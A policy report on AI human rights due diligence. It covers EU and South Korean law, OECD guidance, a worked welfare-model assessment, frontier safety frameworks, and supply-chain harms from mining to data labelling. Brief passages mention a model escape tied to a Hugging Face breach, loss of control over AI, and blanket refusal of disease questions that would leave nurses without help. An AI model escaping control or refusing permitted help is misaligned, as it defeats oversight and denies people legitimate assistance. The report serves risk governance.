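Some deployers must carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The law firm Freshfields notes that the assessment is broader than a data protection assessment and covers rights such as free expression and access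 to justice.

A public hospital that uses the ranking tool would have to assess its effects on applicants' rights, but a private supermarket chain with ten times as many applicants would not, because the duty depends on who uses the tool rather than how severe the harm is. A due diligence law based on the Guiding Principles would cover both.

These rules are not yet in force. The high-risk duties, including the fundamental rights assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It said that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

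The postponement leaves developers a way to avoid the rules. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and further copies of the same model may go on sale without complying. A developer could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but private employers' systems have no deadline.

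### South Korea's AI Basic Act

According to García Salamanca, the third law that OHCHR cites as an emerging model is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act covers companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services using it, including foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users.

Like the EU, South Korea bases coverage on both how AI is used and how much computation is used to train it. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and loans, must manage risks, explain results where technically possible and keep people in charge. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and monitor incidents. This duty covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, that also meet conditions on how advanced and influential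 they are.

The Act is a weak example of mandatory due diligence. Companies that offer high-impact AI need only make an effort to assess its impact on people's basic rights in advance, although public bodies should favour products that have been assessed. The Act does not cover mines or labelling contractors. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won (around 20,000 dollars), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

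### Three companies against the thresholds

Anthropic is a useful example of a large American developer because its filing to go public contains recent revenue figures. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private businesses, revenue was 4.7 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, 11.6 billion in the second and 17.0 billion in the third, or about 33 billion in total. The directive's threshold of €1.5 billion is about 1.73 billion dollars, assuming 1.15 dollars to the euro. Anthropic will likely cross it for 2026, since that would require just over 5 per cent of those nine months' revenue to come from the EU.

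The threshold would have been harder for Anthropic to reach the previous year. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts the company's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, at 4 billion dollars in July 2025 and just over 9 billion by January 2026. Even if Anthropic had earned 9 billion in the whole of 2025, which is an overestimate, 19 per cent of that would have had to come from the EU to reach the threshold.

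The directive covers a non-EU company only if its turnover meets the threshold two years in a row, measured each time in the year before the last financial year. If Anthropic qualifies on its turnover for 2026 and 2027, it would be covered in 2029, just as the law starts to apply. A developer that first passed €1.5 billion in 2029 would not be covered until 2032, three years after the law starts to apply. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew twentyfold in the 15 months to October 2026, so a company could become one of the most influential in the world during that delay.

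The other two companies and their figures are invented. The Chinese developer publishes its model's weights for free and earns €40 million a year in the EU from related services. Its model has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion fragments of data, which gives 7.2 × 10²⁴ training operations. The start-up has 60 employees and a turnover of €8 million. It adapts the Chinese model to rank job applicants, using 10²¹ operations of further training. The figure for Anthropic's training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is also an assumption.

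| Test | Anthropic | Chinese open-weight developer | 60-person start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive | Probably in from 2029 | Out | Out |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In | In, with exemptions | Out |
| EU duties for systemic risk | In | Out, unless the Commission designates the model | Out |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Only for systems it offers for a listed use | Only for systems it offers for a listed use | In |
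| EU fundamental rights assessment | Only if it deploys such a system in a covered role | Same | Out; some of its customers are in |
| South Korea's compute threshold | In, if it meets the other conditions | Out | Out |
| South Korea's high-impact rules | Only for listed uses | Only for listed uses | In, if it sells there |
| A duty on every company, scaled | In | In | In |

The Chinese developer has the fewest obligations, although thousands of firms may depend on its model. The start-up meets none of the size thresholds but has detailed duties because of what its product does. Only Anthropic would have to examine its mineral supply and its data labellers.

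### Open-weight models and the firms that build on them

Turnover is a poor test for a developer that gives its model away, since a model can have millions of users in Europe and earn almost nothing there. The AI Act avoids this problem because a free release also counts as placing a model on the market. It exempts open-source general-purpose models from documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk, but not from the duties on copyright and training data. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or, in most cases, collects personal data in return for access.

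The developer of an open model cannot recall published weights or cut off an abusive customer, so only an assessment before release can still change the outcome. A legislator could therefore attach the duty to the release of any model above a certain compute or capability threshold, whatever the developer earns from it. This would cover some open models despite good reasons for leniency, since outsiders can examine these models and many come from universities or small research groups that could not afford a long assessment.

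Firms that adapt an existing model rarely become responsible for the model itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a firm takes on this responsibility only if its adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the start-up, the limit would be 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, 2,400 times the compute it used. Even above the limit, a firm mainly has to document its own changes.

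Under the guidelines, however, a large developer can pass its duties to a small firm that knows far less about the model. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence and another firm builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that firm counts as the model's provider.

The start-up also needs information it may not be able to get. It cannot explain why its tool marks down career breaks if nobody will tell it what was in the training data. The AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide, and suppliers that don't comply can face fines. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Yet a start-up that downloads a model's weights from a public website has nobody to sign an agreement with, and another part of the Act exempts the model's developer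 from documenting it for firms like this one. Lawmakers could have solved the problem by requiring a minimum set of documents with every release.

In July 2026, the EU also allowed all small and medium-sized firms to set up a simplified quality management system, which the Act had previously allowed only for the smallest. The Act already let small and medium-sized firms simplify their technical documentation and keep their quality controls proportionate to their size. The EU extended both concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business. ACT, a trade association for app developers, had argued that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomes the changes but finds that gaps remain.

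### Covering every company and scaling the effort

The Guiding Principles apply to every company, but what each must do depends on its size and circumstances and on how severe the harm could be. Start-ups, large technology companies and experts who met in Geneva in July 2026 took the same view, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). They also pointed out that start-ups often rely on large companies for models, computing power and data, and have few resources of their own for due diligence. They wanted the large companies to share testing resources and expertise. OHCHR's B-Tech programme and BSR are preparing a practical guide, due in early 2027, for teams that build products on other companies' models.

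Turning this into law is harder, because a company facing a fine needs to know what would have been enough. The EU's directive has usable wording. It requires "appropriate measures" that match the severity and likelihood of the harm and are "reasonably available to the company". For the start-up, that could mean testing its tool on applicants with career breaks or disabilities, talking to groups that represent them, and setting up a way to complain, but it would not mean sending inspectors to Congolese mines.

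A universal duty also gives the regulator far more companies than it can supervise, so most would hear from it only after a complaint. A tiered law would deal with this better than any single threshold. Everyone who develops or deploys AI for a listed use would have a basic duty to assess its effects on people and act on the findings. Developers above a compute threshold would have further duties that start before training, and companies above a turnover threshold would have to cover their full value chain. The regulator would also need the power to designate a company below both thresholds for further duties if its model proves dangerous or widely used. Exceeding either threshold should be enough to trigger the added duties. California's law on frontier developers reserves its fullest duties for companies that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a high-revenue company whose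 model took little compute to train would escape them, as would a low-revenue company whose model took a lot.

The EU could still move in this direction. By 26 July 2031, the Commission must report on whether the directive should return to thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million, and whether companies in high-risk sectors need separate treatment. The EU has not specified those sectors, so AI could be one of them.

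## How a developer assesses what its models do to people's rights

Even when a law requires a developer to assess its models, the company still has to decide what to examine, whom to ask and which findings would justify holding a model back. OHCHR and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, have both published non-binding guidance on these decisions.

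### The guidance from OHCHR and the OECD

OHCHR presented a report on technology companies and AI to the Human Rights Council at its 59th session, in mid-2025. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, the report recommends that states require due diligence throughout the life of an AI system. Companies should set up complaint procedures, consult the people affected, communicate openly about risks and check whether their measures against gender-related harm work. Investors should favour companies that respect human rights when they develop and use AI. The recommendations list what a developer should have in place but don't specify how it should test a model.

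OHCHR's B-Tech programme published three papers on generative AI in 2023. One is a taxonomy that starts from recognised rights, such as privacy, work and the rights of children, and sets out how generative AI could harm each. B-Tech considers thorough due diligence by developers of advanced foundation models an important basis for managing risk along the whole value chain (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*). It also wants companies to consider every human right, because generative AI has so many applications (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance of artificial intelligence*).

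The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) sets out the most detailed procedure. Two OECD committees approved it on 26 January, and Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives 19 February as the publication date. Its steps closely follow those of the Guiding Principles. For each step the OECD gives practical examples and points to matching provisions in other instruments, including the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, so a company can reuse work it has done under one law. But the OECD warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

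AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a page by the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards for companies, calls the OECD's guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for a stronger text, is disappointed that the guidance does not identify AI's many risks to people and the environment (OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). The OECD left out a full list so that the text would not go out of date. A developer can fill the gap by taking its procedure from the OECD and its list of possible harms from B-Tech.

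### One assessment from start to finish

In this invented example, a developer plans to train a general-purpose model, offer it to the public as a chatbot, and sell access to businesses and public bodies. One likely customer is an agency that screens welfare claims.

| Stage | People at risk | Evidence | Whom to consult | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | People whose data or creative work is in the training set; people harmed by earlier models; neighbours of data centres | Past complaints and incidents, court cases, reports by national human rights institutions | Privacy groups, authors, trade unions, local residents | Train as planned, train a smaller model, or stop |
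| During training | Outsiders whose systems the model could reach; anyone a thief could harm with it | Tests at fixed points, security logs | Security specialists and other experts from outside the team | Continue, pause or change the data |
| Before release | Users, and people about whom users make decisions | Realistic test cases, attempts to make the model misbehave | Groups that represent those people, such as advisers to welfare claimants | Release, restrict or delay |
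| After release | The same people, and others whom nobody anticipated | Complaints, appeals, reports from customers and researchers | People who have complained or appealed | Continue, restrict or withdraw |

#### Before and during training

The OECD suggests using a short questionnaire to screen every new system and examining in depth only those that show signs of high risk. Developers should always examine frontier models in depth. If a developer is not confident that it can train a safe model at the size it planned, the OECD suggests training a smaller or weaker one.

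An assessment that starts after training comes too late for some problems. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) points out that retraining is costly once a model has learned patterns from unrepresentative data or data that invades privacy. The developer in the example should therefore check before training whether its data include people's medical or benefit records, and whether the data include enough text in the languages claimants speak.

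A model can hurt people before it has any customers. The OECD lists theft of the model and misuse by insiders among the risks at this stage, and an escape like the one behind the Hugging Face breach is another. The developer should decide before training begins which test results would make it pause, because once it has spent most of its computing budget, it will have a strong reason to explain away a bad result.

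#### Before release

A human rights assessor has to connect test results to the people the model affects. For example, a safety tester might check whether the model summarises a welfare claim accurately, but the assessor also needs to know what happens to a claimant whose mental illness makes the claim hard to follow.

A developer can write pairs of claims that are identical except for one feature, such as a disability or the quality of the claimant's English, and compare the model's recommendations. If the model recommends refusing 4 per cent of claims in fluent English and 7 per cent of the same claims in broken English, the developer has found a specific harm to a specific group, as the Guiding Principles ask. It doesn't yet know how serious the harm is, which depends on whether an official reviews each refusal and how long an appeal takes. Caseworkers and claimants' advisers can answer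 those questions and say whether the invented claims resemble real ones.

The OECD recommends that companies consult people before making major decisions that may affect them, and consider letting some of those people take part in tests. It accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may not be able to consult people about each one, and that consultation on a single product may be practical only where the risk is high. People who know little about AI need the system explained to them first, and advice groups with small budgets may need to be paid for their time.

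The developer then works out how it is involved in each harm. The OECD gives the example of a company that trains a model on its users' private data without properly informing them, and fails to stop the model from revealing the data to others. Such a company causes the harm to privacy. In the welfare case, the developer might contribute to the wrongful refusals if it knew about the 7 per cent and sold the model without disclosing it.

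#### Who can stop a release

The OECD recommends that senior managers oversee due diligence on AI and that the board take broader responsibility. Before release, the developer should also have a response plan that identifies the warning signs, the people who must act on them and the decisions that a machine may take alone. The OECD also lists how binding the plan is, which matters because a plan that the chief executive can waive on launch day is only advisory.

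Türk's July description of human oversight can also serve as a test here. Of the qualities he listed, independence is the hardest to secure, since most people in a company gain from a launch. A legislator could require companies to name an official outside the product team who can delay a release. Only the board could overrule that official, and it would have to do so in writing, with reasons that a regulator may read. Outsiders seldom know whether anyone holds such a power today. The World Benchmarking Alliance assessed 200 technology companies and found that 24 explained how they govern AI internally.

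A developer can restrict a release rather than cancel it. The OECD describes a range of options, from keeping a model closed to letting anyone download it, with staged release in between. A company can also limit how many outputs a user may generate, switch off certain features or prohibit certain uses. The developer in the example could release its chatbot but bar customers from using the model on welfare claims until the developer has fixed the problem with broken English.

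#### After release

The developer should now compare its predictions with what happens. If appeal tribunals overturn far more refusals than the developer predicted, either the tests missed something or the agency is using the model differently from how the developer tested it. A major update, a new country or a new type of customer should lead to a new assessment.

Where severe harm is occurring, or significant harm is imminent, the OECD says the company should responsibly stop development and deployment until it can manage the risks. It sets a "high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing harm, and recommends extensive testing first, ideally with outsiders involved. In extreme cases, the company may never bring the model back. Withdrawing a model can also hurt people, for example if the agency has dismissed its caseworkers and can no longer pay claims without it,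 so the plan should include a way to keep payments going.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to assess

The welfare example assumes that the developer knows about the agency. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know who will use it or for what.

#### Unknown uses

Developers can guess who will buy face recognition software more easily than they can foresee the uses of a general-purpose model, which may draft contracts, advise patients and write computer code. The UN Global Compact adds that many recent AI technologies, including generative models and agents, remain untested at scale.

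The OECD advises companies with many business relationships to identify the general areas where harm is likely to be most significant and start there, considering foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. A developer might choose health, welfare, policing and children's use of chatbots, and write realistic scenarios for each. This reduces thousands of uses to a few dozen scenarios, but it misses uses that nobody has imagined.

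Language models can suggest scenarios that staff have missed. BIICL, a London institute for comparative and international law, examines the use of AI in human rights impact assessments in *No walkovers*. The paper argues that people must keep reviewing the results during and after the process, because older tools may rely on old data. It also says assessors should record which tool and version they used, which harms the tool identified, and whether the human reviewers agreed. A developer takes a particular risk when it uses its own model to look for that model's flaws, because the model may have the same blind spots in both roles.

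Even harms the developer foresees may be hard to fix in the model itself. BSR thinks comprehensive mitigation at this level "may not be possible or appropriate", because the model's uses are still undetermined. Preventing a chatbot from producing hate speech, for example, may require cleaner data from the supplier, more training by the model's developer and better filters in the finished product. A strict filter in the underlying model could also block a charity that collects hate speech as evidence.

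B-Tech sees developers' due diligence as a basis for everyone else's. A developer can correct a flaw once for thousands of customers and tell them about any it could not correct, but it cannot judge each customer's situation for them. The OECD similarly suggests that a few companies, possibly including developers of foundation models, can serve as "control points". A bank, for example, could check that the developer's process is sound instead of repeating its tests, but it would still have to assess how its own staff use the model.

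#### Harms that are spread out and build up

Some harms look minor in any one case but become serious when many organisations use the same model. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, each using a different ranking tool that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified people. If the tools make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five tools use one model and repeat its mistakes, the chance is 1 in 20. Each tool is as accurate as before, but all five employers reject the same qualified people. Real tools probably fall between these extremes, because developers train them on similar data.

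An assessor can find such patterns by comparing outcomes across groups, but this takes more data than companies usually expect. For example, if an agency wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of all claims and disabled people make 5 per cent of claims, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 from disabled people. Even if the error rate for disabled people were 2 per cent, four times the average, the assessor would expect to find only one error among those 50, too few to distinguish from chance. The agency would need to examine many more claims from disabled people. It would also need to know who is disabled, and people may not want to give such sensitive information.

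#### Deployments the developer cannot see

Customers run the model inside their own products and may have promised their users confidentiality, so the developer may not be able to see how it is used. A company that downloads an open model does not have to report anything to the developer. A person whose claim is refused by an agency may not know that an AI system was used in the decision, let alone which one.

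Developers can analyse how people use their own services, ask customers to report problems, open complaint channels and support outside researchers. Each method has drawbacks. Reading conversations to detect abuse can invade the privacy that the assessment is supposed to protect. Customers have little reason to report harm they might have to pay for. Complaints come mostly from people who have the time and know how to complain, so a low number may mean only that the people affected did not know where to write. For the most serious uses, the developer's contract could require customers to share data on outcomes.

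### A worked example of ranking harms

The figures in this example are illustrative. A welfare agency's screening tool decides 2 million claims a year and wrongly denies 0.5 per cent of them. If each claim comes from a different person, that is 10,000 people a year. Testers have also found that one way of misusing the underlying model could kill 100,000 people. They estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of this each year, so the expected number of deaths is 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 a year.

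| Test | Welfare errors | Misuse | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Loss of income, perhaps hunger or eviction | Death | Misuse |
| People affected if it happens | 10,000 a year | 100,000 | Misuse |
| Possibility of repair | Back payments repair much of the harm | None | Misuse |
| Likelihood | Already happening | 1 in 10,000 a year | Welfare errors |
| Expected harm | 10,000 wrongful denials a year | 10 deaths a year | Depends on how one weighs them |

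The misuse ranks first on every measure of severity. The ranking by expected harm depends on how many wrongful denials are as bad as one death. The break-even point is 10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000, so the screening tool ranks first only for someone who considers 1,000 wrongful denials worse than one death.

A wrongful denial can also lead to death. If 1 in 1,000 of the people wrongly denied died as a result, the screening tool would cause 10 deaths a year and hardship for the other 9,990. It would then rank first by expected harm, no matter how hardship is weighed against death.

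The agency's estimate of its error rate is more reliable than its estimate of the chance of an attack, because it can check the error rate against appeals and a sample of old cases, while nobody has records of an attack that has never happened. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths and the break-even point falls to 100 denials per death. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is one death and the break-even point rises to 10,000 denials. A tenfold mistake in either direction is easy to make and could reverse the order.

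Ranking by severity avoids this problem because it depends little on probability. But a harm would rank just as high if its chance were one in a billion, so an assessor could put any imaginable disaster ahead of the loss of income that people are suffering now. A law that adopts this ranking needs a minimum standard of plausibility, such as a test result showing that the model can perform a critical step of the attack.

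The Guiding Principles favour severity, while the OECD defines the significance of a harm by both its severity and its likelihood. If a system has one risk that is unlikely but very severe and another that is very likely but less severe, the OECD expects the company to monitor both and be able to respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". This gives the company a great deal of discretion, which the OECD tries to limit by asking for a credible process, targets with deadlines and openness about the criteria.

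A ranking determines what the company does first, but the company must still deal with the rest. The wrongful denials are an actual harm, so the people affected need their money back, whereas the misuse is a potential harm that needs to be prevented. Work on both could proceed at the same time, because different people would do it. The agency could have an official review each refusal, which would help 8,000 people a year if the reviews caught 80 per cent of the errors. The developer could add a safeguard that halves the chance of the attack, which would avoid five expected deaths a year.

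### How frontier safety frameworks compare

Most frontier developers already assess some risks under a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published one by 2024 and have revised it since.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and the improvement of AI by AI. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

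In the ranking example, these criteria would probably include the misuse and would certainly exclude the welfare errors, which are gradual, partly repairable and well below the threshold. OpenAI doesn't necessarily ignore such harms, since it has other policies on bias and privacy, but the harms fall outside the process in which it sets conditions for releasing its most capable models.

| | Frontier safety framework | Human rights due diligence |
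|---|---|---|
| Starts from | What the model can do | Who could be harmed |
| Covers | A few catastrophic risks | Every recognised right |
| Evidence | Tests of ability and of safeguards | Such tests, plus outcomes and the accounts of people affected |
| People consulted | Mostly technical experts | People at risk and their representatives |
| If the result is bad | Stronger safeguards, or a delay | Prevention, pressure on business partners, remedy |
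| Leaves out | Gradual harm, suppliers, remedy | Ways to measure dangerous abilities; fixed stopping points |

An important strength of the frameworks is that they connect a test result to an action in advance. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In most published human rights assessments, the company does not say what result would have changed its plans.

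Companies write their own frameworks and can change them. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but the public had no say in either. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the Guiding Principles, a rival's conduct does not reduce a company's responsibility.

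### Whether catastrophic risk belongs in human rights terms

The best argument for treating catastrophe as a human rights matter is that it would kill people, and the right to life applies however many victims there are. In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee already tells states to keep private actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The OECD lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among its examples of high-risk uses, alongside recruitment and credit scoring. A government can therefore ask developers to deal with such risks under existing duties, without a new treaty.

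Human rights law also limits what a developer or state may do for the sake of safety. A company could read every user's conversations to look for terrorists, or refuse all questions about infectious disease, which would leave nurses without help. Human rights lawyers would ask whether such a measure is necessary and proportionate, while the frontier frameworks are mainly about whether a safeguard works.

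Sceptics reply that the method does not fit catastrophic AI risks. Future victims are hard to consult, and a loss of control over AI may involve no human abuser to hold to account. Due diligence relies on disclosure, but publishing details of a weapons risk could help attackers. Remedy also means little after a mass death. Some philosophers add that the greatest loss in human extinction would be all the people who never come to exist, who on most accounts hold no rights. On that view, human rights law reaches the right conclusion about extinction but leaves out part of the reason for it.

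Some researchers who study discrimination argue that talk of extinction distracts companies and governments from people whom AI is harming now. Ranking risks strictly by severity could make this worse, because catastrophe would top every list. Specialists in weapons risks worry instead that a broad review would reduce their subject to one item among thirty, assessed by a generalist with no training in virology.

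Most of these objections concern how to assess catastrophic risk, and do not show that it falls outside the right to life. Some have partial answers, since public health agencies and randomly chosen citizens can speak for a population that nobody can consult in full, and the Guiding Principles allow a company to withhold information that would endanger people. The worry about attention is a good reason to keep the two assessments separate, each with its own staff and budget, and to give both to the person who decides on release. A due diligence law could accept a frontier framework as the method for assessing catastrophic risks, as long as the company also assesses the other risks.

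### What published assessments contain

Companies rarely publish such assessments in full, so there are few examples to follow. One of the clearest covers a narrow product, a Google service that recognises celebrities in films and photographs. BSR assessed the service in 2019 and published a summary. It found risks to rights including privacy, free expression and equal treatment. Google offered the service only to approved media and entertainment companies and limited it to a set list of celebrities, who could opt out. The assessment was useful because Google knew what the product was for and could choose its customers, which is much harder with a general-purpose model.

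In February 2025, BSR took on the harder task of assessing generative AI as a whole. It drew on desk research, interviews and lessons from unpublished assessments it had carried out for companies over two years. The interviews covered researchers, civil society groups and businesses across the value chain, but BSR left out suppliers of hardware and infrastructure.

It grouped the main risks under six headings: equality, access to information, privacy, economic and social rights, bodily integrity, and freedom of thought. It also found that the companies closest to a particular use are often best placed to notice harm, but many are small and lack the skills to correct a model, so they need help from the developer.

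BSR did not assess a particular model, so its findings cannot show whether any one product discriminates. It also has a possible conflict of interest, because its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. But BSR has seen more companies' internal assessments than most outsiders have, and it published its method for others to criticise.

After shareholders asked for an assessment of Microsoft's products for US law enforcement, the company commissioned one from the law firm Foley Hoag, which published it in June 2023. The firm analysed how far Microsoft is responsible for harm connected with police systems, including the Domain Awareness System, a surveillance network that Microsoft built with the New York police. In the opening summary, the firm calls Microsoft "a human rights leader among technology companies".

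Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* supports the recommendations but calls the results "extremely disappointing". Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with investors, objects that the assessors ignored current guidance on when a technology company causes, contributes to or is directly linked to harm from the use of its products. A company's responsibility to provide remedy depends on which of these applies, so a client can save a great deal of money if its assessors find that it was less involved in the harm.

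### Signs of a poor assessment

A regulator, investor or journalist can often recognise a weak assessment without access to the model. These are warning signs, and a company may be able to explain any one of them:

- The assessors mention "vulnerable groups" but never say which people could be harmed, or how.
- They began after the company had announced the launch date, and nothing about the product changed as a result.
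- They tested the company's own chatbot, although most people encounter the model through other companies' products.
- They give an average error rate with no breakdown by group, or tested only in English.
- They interviewed experts and business partners but nobody who could be on the receiving end of a decision, and they record no disagreement.
- They rank harms by the danger of lawsuits and bad publicity, which measures the risk to the company.
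- They class every harm as directly linked, and give no reasons for ruling out contribution.
- They accept a model's account of its own risks, with no record of who checked it.
- They recommend improvements without naming a person, a budget or a deadline.
- They do not say what finding would have stopped the release.
- The assessment covers a version of the model that the company has since replaced.

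## Checking suppliers of minerals, chips, computing and data work

A frontier model depends on workers ranging from miners in Congo to data labellers in Nairobi. Its developer knows far less about these workers' conditions than about the model's test results, and usually knows least about the most distant suppliers, where some of the most serious harm occurs.

### The upstream chain

| Link | Main rights at stake | Likely responsible company | What the developer can see |
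|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Life, safety, freedom from child and forced labour | Mine operators, traders, smelters | Often a list of smelters, rarely the mines |
| Chip making | Health, freedom from forced labour | Manufacturers, component makers, recruitment agents | The chip's designer and manufacturer, seldom their own suppliers |
| Data centres | Health, water, a clean environment | The developer at its own sites; otherwise the cloud provider or power company | Everything at its own sites; elsewhere, what the provider discloses |
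| Collecting training data | Privacy, authors' rights | The developer or a data broker | Its own collection, but little about data it buys |
| Labelling data and reviewing harmful content | Fair pay, health, privacy, trade union rights | The labelling contractor and its subcontractors | The contractor and the finished labels, often not the workers |

Developers have the least excuse for ignorance about training data because they collect much of it themselves, though contractors can also be involved. Eastern Eye reports that people working through Outlier, a platform run by the labelling company Scale AI, described assignments that involved scraping social media.

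Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, examined more than a dozen enacted and proposed due diligence laws and found that only some apply to AI companies. Many focus on physical goods, so a law might cover the tantalum in a chip but not the people who label data.

The OECD's AI guidance has the opposite gap. It covers data work and chip manufacturers but leaves mining and the manufacture of hardware components to separate guidance. Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, calls it "rather absurd" to exclude the worst harms. The OECD has had detailed guidance on minerals from conflict areas since 2011, so the objection is overstated, but a developer that follows only the AI guidance will miss harms in mining.

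### Minerals and chips

The Democratic Republic of the Congo produced about three-quarters of the world's mined cobalt in 2024. Some of it came from small mines where children work and tunnels collapse. Traders sell the ore to refiners, mostly in China, who mix material from many mines, and after that nobody can tell from the metal where it came from.

Companies concentrate their checks on smelters and refiners, because there are only a few hundred for the main metals. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, arranges audits of them, and a developer can ask its hardware suppliers which ones they use. But the ore's origin may be obscured before it reaches a smelter. In December 2024, UN experts on Congo reported that the armed group M23 had sent at least 150 tonnes of tantalum ore to Rwanda, where it was mixed with local production. A smelter's records might list that ore only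 as a Rwandan export.

Chip factories use toxic chemicals. In 2018 Samsung, which makes memory chips, apologised for failing to manage health risks at its plants. It agreed to pay up to 150 million won (then about 130,000 dollars) to each worker who had developed certain cancers or other illnesses.

Migrant workers who borrow money to pay a recruitment agent may be unable to leave a bad job. Verité, a labour rights group, interviewed 501 electronics workers in Malaysia and concluded in 2014 that 28 per cent were in forced labour. The figure is old and covers electronics in general, but companies still package and test many chips in Malaysia.

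### Data centres and their neighbours

A developer causes the harm if it owns a data centre that pollutes a neighbourhood. If it rents computing from a cloud provider whose data centre does the polluting, it is usually only linked to the harm, though it might contribute by demanding capacity before the provider has a proper power supply.

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Their effects on local communities vary widely. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the state legislature's audit commission found in December 2024 that most sites used no more water than a large office building, though a few used much more. The commission estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state, but that growing demand for power could add 14 to 37 dollars to a typical household's monthly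 bill by 2040.

Neighbours often struggle to get such figures for a single site. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to protect Google's water use as a trade secret. It gave up in 2022, and the records showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water.

Air pollution is the main complaint in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI powered a data centre with gas turbines before it had an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in 2025. Tests done for the city that June found no dangerous pollution, but the Center objected that the tests had not measured ozone. The county permitted 15 turbines in July.

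Objections can change a data centre's design. In February 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly revoked Google's permit for a data centre in Santiago because the assessment had not covered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google later said it would start again with an air-cooled design, which uses less water but generally more electricity.

These cases suggest that a developer should ask a cloud provider for each site's water use, power sources and backup generators, and for a record of local objections. A company-wide average can hide heavy water use at a data centre in a dry area.

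### What recent studies found about data work

Three recent studies give the most detail on pay and conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, presents a survey of data workers in the United States. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) presents a survey of Kenyan workers, carried out with the country's Data Labelers Association. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) reports the results of interviews by the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works with Europeans who work through Outlier.

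| Study | Sample | Pay | Unpaid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 US workers, 15 of them also interviewed | Median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week | 66% wait at least three hours a week for tasks; only 30% are paid for waiting |
| WageIndicator | 57 Kenyan workers | Average of about 26,100 shillings ($200) a month for men and 21,800 for women, from their main platform or employer | Women average 20 unpaid hours a month |
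| DiPLab and Reversing.Works | 35 European workers | Average of about €1,200 a month, 30% below the cost of living | Outlier does not pay for waiting |

None of these samples is random. The American organisers recruited partly through worker networks, and the Kenyan workers answered during mass layoffs, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. But unpaid time appears in all three studies, across different countries and employers.

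Unpaid time makes an hourly rate misleading. An American who works 29 hours a week at the median wage of 15 dollars an hour earns 435 dollars. If that person also spends eight unpaid hours waiting, the real rate is 435 ÷ 37, or 11.76 dollars an hour.

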